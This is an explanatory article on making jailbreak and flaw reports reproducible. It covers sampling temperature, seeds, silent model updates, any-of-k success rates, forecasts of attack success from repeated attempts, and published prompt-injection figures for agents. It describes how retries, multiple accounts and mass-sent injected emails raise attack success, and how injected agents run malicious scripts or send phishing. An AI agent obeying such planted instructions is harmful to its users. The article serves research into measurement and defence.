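# Making jailbreak and failure reports reproducible across sampling randomness and model updates

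## What a jailbreak or failure report records

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and configure them to refuse some requests, like those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it is meant to refuse. Researchers, customers and paid testers look for jailbreaks and report them to the developer, publish them, or both.

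A jailbreak is one kind of flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allow someone or something to violate a stated or implied policy on safety or security. A flaw doesn't require an attacker. For example, a medical chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose also has a flaw. The paper defines an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident hazards, and security professionals call them vulnerabilities.

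A good report of an ordinary software bug lists steps that someone else can follow to get the same result. This often fails with language models, because the same input can produce different outputs and the provider can change the model without telling anyone. A developer who tries a reported jailbreak and gets a refusal therefore learns little. The reporter may have been wrong, the refusal may have been a chance result of sampling, or the model may have changed since the report.

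### The parts of a test

A test starts from a goal, which is one harmful request that the tester wants to see answered. The tester sends the request verbatim or rewritten. An attempt is one input and the one output it produces. The target is the complete system under test, meaning the model, its standing instructions, its sampling settings and any filters. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the output counts as a success.

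Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this down compactly. A harmful request $P$ goes to a system $L$ with configuration $\phi$, and the response is $R = L(P; \phi)$. An attack is a transformation $\tau$ that turns $P$ into a different prompt $\tau(P)$. The judge $J$ looks at a response and a request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the result of one attempt is

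$$J(L(\tau(P); \phi); P).$$

The last $P$ in that expression is the original request. The judge compares the response with this request rather than with the rewritten prompt because, according to the survey *SoK* (2026), rewriting may change the wording so much that the prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

Most published tests use many goals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), for instance, tried eight attacks on the same 50 harmful requests. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals that count as successful under a stated rule. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading because it suggests a share of attacks.

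A tester who makes several attempts per goal needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one. The one-shot rate is the attack success rate (ASR) when each goal gets a single attempt. The any-of-k rate counts a goal as successful if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The all-of-k rate counts a goal only if all k attempts, or all k verdicts, are successes.

### How a model samples its output

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a random generator picks one token according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next scores. A different pick near the start can therefore lead to an entirely different answer.

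Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters each choice. The software divides every score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities. The database company Neo4j works through a case with three candidate words in *GenAI and GraphRAG*:

| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
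| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The words stay in the same order of likelihood, but the least likely one goes from rare to nearly one draw in five. For a model that almost always refuses, the opening words of a harmful answer are unlikely in the same way as "friend". That would fit a result in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), where one attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. However, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four attacks and found that temperature did not move their success rates in a consistent direction. Two related settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

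At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score, so no random draw remains. Monteuuis and colleagues still saw some models vary at this setting, so the developer Cohere is only nearly right when it tells users in *Temperature* that the output will always be the same. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes that earlier researchers identified: the number of requests the hardware processes together, the numerical precision, and the type of chip. Each affects the rounding errors in the arithmetic, which can shift the scores slightly and swap two tokens that almost tie.

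A seed is the number that starts the random generator. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the generator repeats its draws. Cohere offers a seed to developers who want repeatable behaviour, but warns in *Predictable outputs* that model updates may invalidate it. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" in *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*.

The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from users, that the operator of a service places before the user's input. It may give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of forbidden topics.

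### What can differ between two runs

Suppose a reporter finds a jailbreak on Monday and a checker tries exactly the same input on Friday. Six things may still differ between the two attempts.

- The random draws. Unless both people use the same seed, and the provider supports seeds at all, each attempt is a fresh draw.

- The sampling settings. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can fix and publish all of them. For two of the three models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the researchers gave temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9, seed 0 and several more. Customers of a hosted model may have no such control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. What they can set is an effort level, which governs how deeply the model reasons before it answers. Its default is "high" on Claude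 Fable 5.2 and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so two testers who both leave the setting alone may be running different ones.

- The system prompt. It can change daily without anyone editing it, because some providers insert the current date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions over one week at temperature 0, leaving their own system prompt empty, and its accuracy moved by up to 4%. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. These were ordinary test questions, so the size of the effect on jailbreaks is unknown, but a checker who copies every visible setting can evidently still face a slightly different target.

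- The filters around the model. Several Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, a developer can arrange for another Claude model to answer the declined request, and later turns of that conversation may then go straight to the second model for about an hour. The response names the model that produced it. A tester who overlooks this field could report a jailbreak of the wrong model. Filters can also separate two closely related products: Claude Fable 5 has these classifiers and Claude Mythos 5 does not, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

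- The model version. A snapshot is a fixed, usually dated, version under its own name, such as the GPT-5.1 snapshot of 13 November 2025 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. Providers can also make silent revisions, changes to the target that they do not announce. Most reporting forms nevertheless ask only for the model's name, as Longpre and colleagues found.

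- The judge. Two people may disagree about a vague or half-finished answer. A judge that is itself a language model also samples its output, so it can call one and the same response harmful on one occasion and harmless on the next.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

The standard terms are of limited help here because different fields define them differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) even swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020. Under the current definitions, set out in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, a different team reproduces a result by using the same experimental set-up and replicates it by building its own materials. Studies of commercial language models fit neither definition well, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), because the model may have changed between the two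 runs and the original materials are often incomplete. Usage differs again in political science, where *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) uses "replicability" when data, code and model all stay the same, and "reproducibility" when the same model is applied to new data.

It is easier to drop the contested words and ask three plain questions.

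Whether the same input works again on the same target should be judged statistically. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual outputs differ. By this standard, someone checking a jailbreak report should expect the input to succeed about as often as it did for the reporter, but not necessarily on the first try or with the same output.

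One test of a reported rate is whether another team gets the same rate with its own code and quite possibly its own judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks, matching the original settings as closely as it could. Its success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above.

Persistence is whether an attack still works on a later version of the model. If it no longer works, that is not evidence against the original report, because the developer may have fixed the flaw.

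The answers can differ, because an attack may work nine times in ten on one snapshot, for every team that tries it, and then fail every time after an update.

### An invented report: "worked 3 times out of 10"

A reporter has an input that sometimes gets a company's chatbot to answer one harmful request. The reporter sends this input ten times, each in a new conversation, reads the outputs and counts three as successes. The reporter then sends the company the input, the name of the model and one sentence: "This worked 3 times out of 10."

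Even that sentence is ambiguous. It could describe one attempt at each of ten goals, which would make 30% a one-shot ASR. Here it describes ten attempts at a single goal, so 30% is an estimate of how often one input works. One goal is too few to compute an informative ASR.

Three successes in ten attempts are hard to attribute to a freak event. If the input worked only one time in a hundred, the odds of three or more successes in ten attempts would be about 1 in 9,000. But ten attempts give only a loose estimate of the true success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, a checker who tries once will see the input fail 70% of the time, so one failure is not grounds for rejecting the report. A checker who tries ten times will see ten failures with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so that result would make it reasonable to suspect that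 something besides luck is different. These calculations assume that the ten attempts were independent and reached the same target, but the reporter has given no evidence of either.

The company cannot tell whether the results agree, because it does not know the settings, the system prompt or what the reporter counted as a success. If one of the three successes was a vague half-answer, a stricter judge would have counted only two.

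The message includes neither a date nor a model snapshot, so whether the flaw persists is unknown. If the company gets ten refusals a month later, it cannot tell whether an update removed the flaw or its ten attempts failed to trigger it.

How this goal counts toward an ASR also depends on the success rule. If the input works with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance of $k$ successes is $p^k$. For $p = 0.3$ and ten attempts, the goal has about a 97% chance of counting as a success under the any-of-10 rule and about a 6 in a million chance under the all-of-10 rule. The reporter's results make the goal a success under the first rule and a failure under the second. The one-shot verdict depends on which output came first.

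Researchers hold three views on how to measure jailbreak success. Some accept a single success, because it proves that the target can produce the harmful output. Others count only repeatable success, because a lucky sample or lenient grading can make an unreliable attack look effective. A third group holds that researchers must first define what a success rate estimates, and that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things.

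## The view that one success is enough

If a chatbot has once given usable instructions for a weapon, its developer can no longer claim that it never does. One saved output refutes the claim, even if the chatbot later refuses, provided the tester kept the input and can name the system they attacked. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, long relied on this kind of evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teamers traditionally wanted qualitative information about weaknesses and the attacks that expose them, and increasingly report success rates as well. One good example per weakness is enough for the older, qualitative purpose.

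Failed attempts prove much less than one success does. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read. In a blog post about it, Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 0.05% of the time, but a different attack could have any success rate. The US standards agency NIST recommends competitions between human attackers because real adversaries keep adapting their techniques to particular targets, so tests have to keep changing too. Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, describes one such competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

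A single output is poor evidence of frequency, however. If a tester got it once in 200 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. The content of the output also matters. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals against a defended version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded at least one success for 67 goals, but the outputs for only 24 goals included any operationally useful details. In the invented report of an input that worked three times out of ten, the company should therefore accept the flaw as real if even one of the three outputs still counts as a success after a careful reading.

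### The arithmetic of retrying

The other argument for this view is that attackers can usually try again after a refusal and can automate the retries. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, as in the invented report.

A safeguard that fails once in a hundred attempts has $p = 0.01$. An attacker has about a 10% chance of getting past it in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 95% in three hundred, so it mostly just delays someone who needs only one harmful answer.

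Safety results often average over attempts instead, and the average can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues compared two safeguards on Google's Gemma-2-9B, again with 100 goals and 100 attempts at each. The first safeguard stopped 99.8% of attempts and the second stopped 95.6%. Yet attackers who could use all 100 attempts succeeded on 12 goals against the first and 10 against the second. The second safeguard let through roughly twenty times as many attempts, but these were concentrated on fewer goals.

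### Goals of differing difficulty

A test set contains easy and hard goals, so $p$ varies across goals. The any-of-k rate for the whole set is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over its goals, which depends on the spread of $p$ as well as its mean.

A common way to describe the spread is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its density is

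$$\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad B(a,b)=\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp,$$

where $B(a,b)$ is just the constant that makes the total probability 1. To get the average chance that all $k$ attempts fail, multiply the density by $(1-p)^k$ and integrate. The multiplication raises the exponent of $(1-p)$ by $k$, so the integral in the numerator becomes $B(a,b+k)$, and

$$\text{any-of-}k\text{ rate} = 1-\frac{B(a,b+k)}{B(a,b)}.$$

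If the success probabilities of a set of goals follow Beta(1,4), their mean is $a/(a+b)$, or 20%. Most of the goals have a success probability below the mean. About a third are below 10%, and only about 6% are above 50%. Since $B(1,b)=1/b$, the formula reduces to $1-4/(4+k) = k/(k+4)$. The table compares this set with two others that have the same mean.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has p = 20% | p follows Beta(1,4) | A fifth of goals always succeed, the rest never |
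|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 71% | 20% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 93% | 20% |

A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish these sets. Retrying is a serious threat in the first two but achieves nothing in the last, where every retry has the same result as the first attempt.

Published figures usually fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection, a single strong attack got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every case had the same 4.7% chance, the formula for a single goal would give 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The first figure is close to the measured rate, but the second is far too high, presumably because some cases are much harder than others.

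### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Making thousands of attempts at every goal takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict the result from a smaller test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SABER, which assumes that the success probabilities in a test set follow a Beta distribution.

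The tester first makes $n$ attempts at each goal and counts the successes. Next comes a search for the values of $a$ and $b$ under which those counts would be most likely. The last step uses the fact that, when $k$ is large, the share of goals that still hold out shrinks in proportion to $k^{-a}$. If $\text{ASR}_n$ is the measured any-of-n rate, the prediction for a larger number $N$ is

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

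In the Beta(1,4) example, 3.8% of goals still have no successful attempt after 100 attempts. With $a = 1$, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to a tenth, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 99.6%, which matches the exact formula. With $a = 0.3$, the same tenfold increase would only halve the share.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request and compared it with the measured rate. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The baseline, which puts each request's observed success frequency straight into $1-(1-p)^k$, was off by 12.04.

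If a goal has a true success rate of 1 in 500, most tests of 100 attempts yield no success, and the baseline then assigns it a probability of zero for any number of further attempts. But an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. The baseline's estimate was too low in eleven of the twelve combinations and exactly right in the other, where attacks had achieved every goal.

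An average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but SABER was tested on only two fairly small models, and its worst miss was about 6 points. The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ also apply only to the set of goals, attack, target and judge they were fitted on. A Beta distribution cannot represent a group of goals with a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100% with more attempts. If a filter reliably blocks some goals, a forecast far beyond the measured range will be too high.

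The shape of the growth curve can vary too. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derive that the chance of no failure in $k$ attempts falls as a power of $k$ when some cases have a failure probability arbitrarily close to zero, and exponentially when every case has at least some fixed, nonzero probability of failure.

Feng and colleagues' most useful result for defenders of the any-of-k rate may be that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower one-shot rate than another but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. At 1,000 attempts, its rate was about 93%, compared with about 75% for the other, so a developer who looked only at one-shot rates would have focused on the wrong attack.

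### What developers and governments report

Most published success rates for several different numbers of attempts come from tests of prompt injection against agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. In these tests, an attempt succeeds when the agent follows the planted instruction.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran an early test of this kind. It first worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to develop new attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025, CAISI reported results on its *Technical Blog* for five harmful tasks, including running a malicious script and sending phishing emails. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If all five tasks had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100%, so at least one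 task must have remained hard. CAISI recommends multi-attempt testing where attackers can try repeatedly, and notes that retrying helps them most when it takes few resources.

Anthropic has since regularly reported attack success rates at several attempt counts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks in a coding environment failed on all 200 attempts, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the agent operated a graphical interface. The graphical interface rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

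Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected because they had worked well across different models.

| Target | 1 attempt | More attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | CAISI |
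| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | Anthropic |

The tests differ too much to compare all five rows, but the last two come from the same benchmark. On that benchmark, the most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts.

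Anthropic also publishes results from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists successes in 0.56% of coding attempts and in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success. In computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios.

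Counting failed attempts can rank models differently from counting scenarios with at least one failure. In the September computer-use test, Fable 5.1 failed on two attempts out of 2,800 and Opus 5 on five, but Fable 5.1's failures were in two scenarios and Opus 5's were all in one. Anthropic treats the difference between the models as noise, which seems right for such small numbers.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score. Its August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were also averages, about 0.05% for direct attacks by an automated attacker and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The second figure is little help in estimating what a persistent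 attacker could do. If attacks always succeed in 3.77% of scenarios and never in the rest, the any-of-100 rate is also 3.77%. If all scenarios are equally vulnerable, it is about 98%.

### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas treat attempts as fresh draws, which they not always are. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks always produced the same input for a given goal. They had also set the target's temperature to 0 with a fixed seed, so their hundred attempts were in effect one attempt repeated a hundred times. Reading the stored outputs did not reveal the problem, because each one was genuine. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

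As a check, they propose dividing the number of distinct outputs for each goal by the number of attempts. In the corrected experiment, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1. A low value calls for a closer look but doesn't always indicate an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

Those who accept a single success can reasonably reply that they need independence to predict the outcome of further attempts, but not to count successes that have already happened. If the 73rd attempt produced the harmful output, the target can produce it, however similar the first 72 were.

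Dependence can also help the attacker. A person who has seen ten refusals will change the input, and may do better on the eleventh attempt than by resampling the same input. A formula that assumes the old attack is repeated would miss this improvement, which can be large. In CAISI's tests in a simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while the strongest attack developed specifically for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

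A harder problem for the view is that the any-of-k rate no longer distinguishes between targets once $k$ is large enough. In Anthropic's September card, a stronger version of Shade broke 36 of 40 coding scenarios for Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking and all 40 for Claude Opus 5, but it succeeded in 19% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 91% against Opus 5. A customer choosing between the two would surely want to know about that difference, which the count of broken scenarios almost hides. More attempts also give the judge more chances to call a harmless output harmful.

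The sensible response is to report either the whole curve or how many attempts an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues' method can estimate that number too. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it predicted that 466 attempts per goal would succeed on 95% of goals, and the measured number was 484.

### When the provider intervenes

An attacker who sends hundreds of harmful requests to a hosted model may be stopped before finishing. Anthropic describes its own 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the exact target in advance and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes training that allows the model's behaviour to be adjusted for users flagged as potentially high risk, so $p$ may change partway through such a user's attack.

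A simple model gives an idea of what bans can achieve. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $q$. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and no bans, a patient attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If 5% of failed attempts lead to a ban, the chance of succeeding before a ban drops to about 17%. Even a fairly weak detector therefore helps a lot, and a high any-of-1,000 rate can greatly overstate the danger to a well-monitored service.

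Defenders of the view reply that a ban applies to one account, and an attacker may have several. With ten accounts that the provider cannot link, the 17% rises to 84%. Bans don't help once a developer has released a model's weights, because attackers can run the model on their own machines, as Zhang and colleagues did with all their targets.

Prompt injection also gets around limits on individual accounts. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is 63%. The provider would see one suspicious email per customer, and none of those customers is the attacker.

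## The view that only repeatable success should count

There are practical and scientific arguments for counting only repeatable success. A company that receives a jailbreak report will want to see the failure for itself before it changes anything, and an input that rarely works can take its staff many tries to reproduce. Researchers who count whatever worked once may also be publishing success rates that depend a good deal on luck.

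The rules of bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reports, reflect the practical argument. Anthropic pays only for reports detailed enough to reproduce the issue, and Microsoft requires flaws in its Copilot assistant to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. In March 2026, OpenAI set a threshold for its safety bug bounty, under which planted text that hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme and runs occasional private campaigns for certain types of harm, so the 50% threshold is not a general standard for jailbreaks.

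### How many tries a checker needs

Suppose an input works on 5% of attempts and the company tries it ten times. All ten tries fail with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The company will therefore conclude "could not reproduce" more often than not, even when the report is honest and the company checks it in good faith.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the checker needs enough tries $n$ that $(1-p)^n$ is no more than 0.05, which means

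$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.05$ the answer is 59.

| True success rate | Chance that ten tries all fail | Tries for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

In the invented report of three successes in ten attempts, nine tries would be enough if the true rate were 30%. But the results are also compatible with a rate of about 7%, which would require more than 40 tries.

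Ten refusals are also weak evidence that an input never works. They rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. The usual formulas give an estimated rate of zero with a standard error of zero, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not establish a true probability of zero. With so few tries, a threshold like OpenAI's is noisy too. If a checker makes ten tries and requires at least five successes, an input with a true success rate of 50% will pass only 62% of the time, and one with a rate of 40% will pass 37% of the time.

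Fixes are also harder to verify when an input succeeds only rarely. If an input used to work nine times in ten, two refusals in a row are good evidence that something has changed, but if it used to work one time in twenty, the company needs 59 refusals in a row to reach the usual 5% significance level. An engineer with a long list of flaws therefore has a decent reason to start with the ones that can be reproduced reliably.

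### Luck in published rates

Many automated attacks generate one candidate input after another and stop when a judge calls an output harmful, so even rare errors by the judge make a false success likely in a long search. Suppose none of the outputs is harmful but the judge mislabels one in a thousand. After 10,000 candidates, the chance of at least one false success is over 99.99%, and the goal counts as a success in the attack success rate (ASR).

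Genuine successes have a milder version of the same problem. If the success probabilities of the inputs in a pool follow the Beta(1,4) distribution from the previous section, the average input works 20% of the time. Inputs that succeed on their first attempt are better than average, but a researcher who saves them as "working jailbreaks" can expect two in three to fail on the next attempt.

Attacks that succeed once often fail when rerun. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that successful text inputs worked on average only 30% of the time when the researchers drew new outputs at temperature 1. The repeat success rate was somewhat higher in a prompt-injection competition with 464 participants, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models that each had originally broken. Many failed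 the second time, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### What *The Great Pretender* measured

The fullest case for repeatability is *The Great Pretender*, which Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of the chip company Qualcomm published in May 2026. They begin with a complaint many testers will recognise, that a method has a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 80% but the input it produces works in only five of ten attempts. From this they argue that ASR is unstable and that published rates are systematically inflated.

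Their remedy is a metric called Consistency for Attack Success, which requires $k$ consecutive harmful verdicts, with $k$ set to 1, 5 or 10. They apply it at two points. During the search, a candidate input must receive $k$ harmful verdicts before the attack accepts it. After the search, the finished attack must receive $k$ harmful verdicts again to count towards the ASR. The two values of $k$ can differ, so the researchers could combine a lax search with a strict evaluation or the reverse.

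They tested four published attacks on five open models: three Llama models from Meta with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, a small Gemma model from Google and a small Granite model from IBM. (The paper gives the Granite version as 3.2 in one place and 4.0 in another.) The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers repeated each search with five seeds and varied the temperatures of the target and judge separately.

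| Change | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Verdicts required at evaluation, from 1 to 10 | falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Verdicts required during the search, from 1 to 10 | rises by up to 30 points |
| Judge temperature at evaluation, from 0 to 1 | falls by up to 54 points |
| Different seed for the search | moves by up to 20 points, in no consistent direction |

The all-of-10 rate was 12 to 24 points lower than the single-verdict rate in every configuration tested, though the paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 30. Some drop was inevitable, because a result that passes all ten verdicts has also passed the first, so only the size of the drop is informative.

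The second row of the table may matter more to developers. When an attack had to satisfy the stricter rule during its search, the search continued until it found a candidate that did, and this recovered most or all of the loss. Inputs were therefore fragile partly because searches stopped too early, and an attacker who cares about consistency can run a longer search.

### Repeated verdicts on one output

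The experiment seems to have measured something narrower than the abstract describes. The abstract says the drop occurs when an input "needs to succeed on more than one attempt", which suggests ten fresh outputs from the target. But the paper defines the evaluation setting as the number of consecutive judge evaluations, and its formula applies the rule to a single response, so the judge read the same output up to ten times.

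The results fit this reading. At judge temperature 0, the all-of-10 rate equalled the one-verdict rate. If the target had written ten new outputs at a temperature above 0, some sets would have mixed refusals with other responses, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have rejected those sets. With only one output to judge, a consistent judge gives the same verdict ten times, so the drop disappears. Monteuuis and colleagues also attribute the drop to the judge's randomness.

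For example, suppose the judge gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 90% for some output. At temperature 0 it always picks that label. At temperature 1 it picks it nine times in ten, so the chance of getting it ten times in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The output and the judge's probability are the same in both cases. Requiring ten "unsafe" labels in a row is an indirect way of requiring a higher probability, which a tester running an open judge could read directly.

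The 12 to 24 points therefore measure how often the judge gives conflicting verdicts, not how often a jailbreak fails when someone tries it again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* similarly distinguishes collecting several responses within one run from repeating the whole procedure. The best evidence that jailbreaks themselves are unreliable comes from the reruns described earlier, in which the target produced new outputs.

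The paper is also inconsistent about judge temperature. Its summary says that a higher temperature inflates success rates, but in its results the all-of-k rate falls. Both can be true under different scoring rules. With one verdict per output, a high-temperature judge will sometimes mark as a success an output it would usually mark as safe, and a long search will find such outputs. With ten verdicts, the same randomness makes it almost certain that at least one will be "safe".

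The paper's confidence intervals assume 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, but some of its tests use only ten prompts. Even with five seeds each, ten prompts give only 50 results. At a rate of 50%, the uncertainty is then about 13 percentage points either way, and more if results for the same prompt resemble each other. The researchers tested only open models with fairly weak safety training, and they leave unresolved whether the findings hold for commercial models.

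### Are published rates inflated?

The claim of systematic inflation goes further than this evidence supports. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published attacks, their success rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones, with 16 attacks above and 14 below. Their procedure favoured agreement somewhat, since they revised and reran an attack only if it had fallen more than 10 points short. They also used each paper's success criterion, so a lenient criterion would have raised the rebuilt attack's rate as much as the original's. The result is therefore good evidence that other teams can recover published rates, but it is not evidence that the attacks are dependable.

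Reporting only the best-performing setting is a better-documented source of inflation. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack on the model Mistral-7B in 36 configurations, with 100 goals in each. The best configuration succeeded on 81% of goals and the average one on about 16%. A paper that reported only the 81% would overstate the average result about fivefold. It would also understate what an attacker could achieve by trying all 36 configurations, because the attack succeeded on every goal in at least one of them.

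Monteuuis, Chen and Petit hoped that their metric would support the security benchmarks of MLCommons, an industry consortium. All three co-wrote the resulting benchmark, which came out in October. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) cite the Qualcomm study to show that randomness makes a single ASR hard to reproduce, but they keep the ordinary ASR because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work. They score one response per prompt. They also report that they could not always reproduce published rates, and they offer three explanations: differing definitions of success, newer models, and attacks that transfer poorly between models.

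### Dependable attacks and exposed targets

The all-of-k rule came from tests of useful work. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that handle customer service, introduced it because such agents have to be consistent. It also supplies a way to estimate the rate from a limited number of attempts. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

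$$\text{all-of-}k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For the invented report, with three successes in ten, the all-of-3 estimate is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. The matching any-of-3 estimate is 71%.

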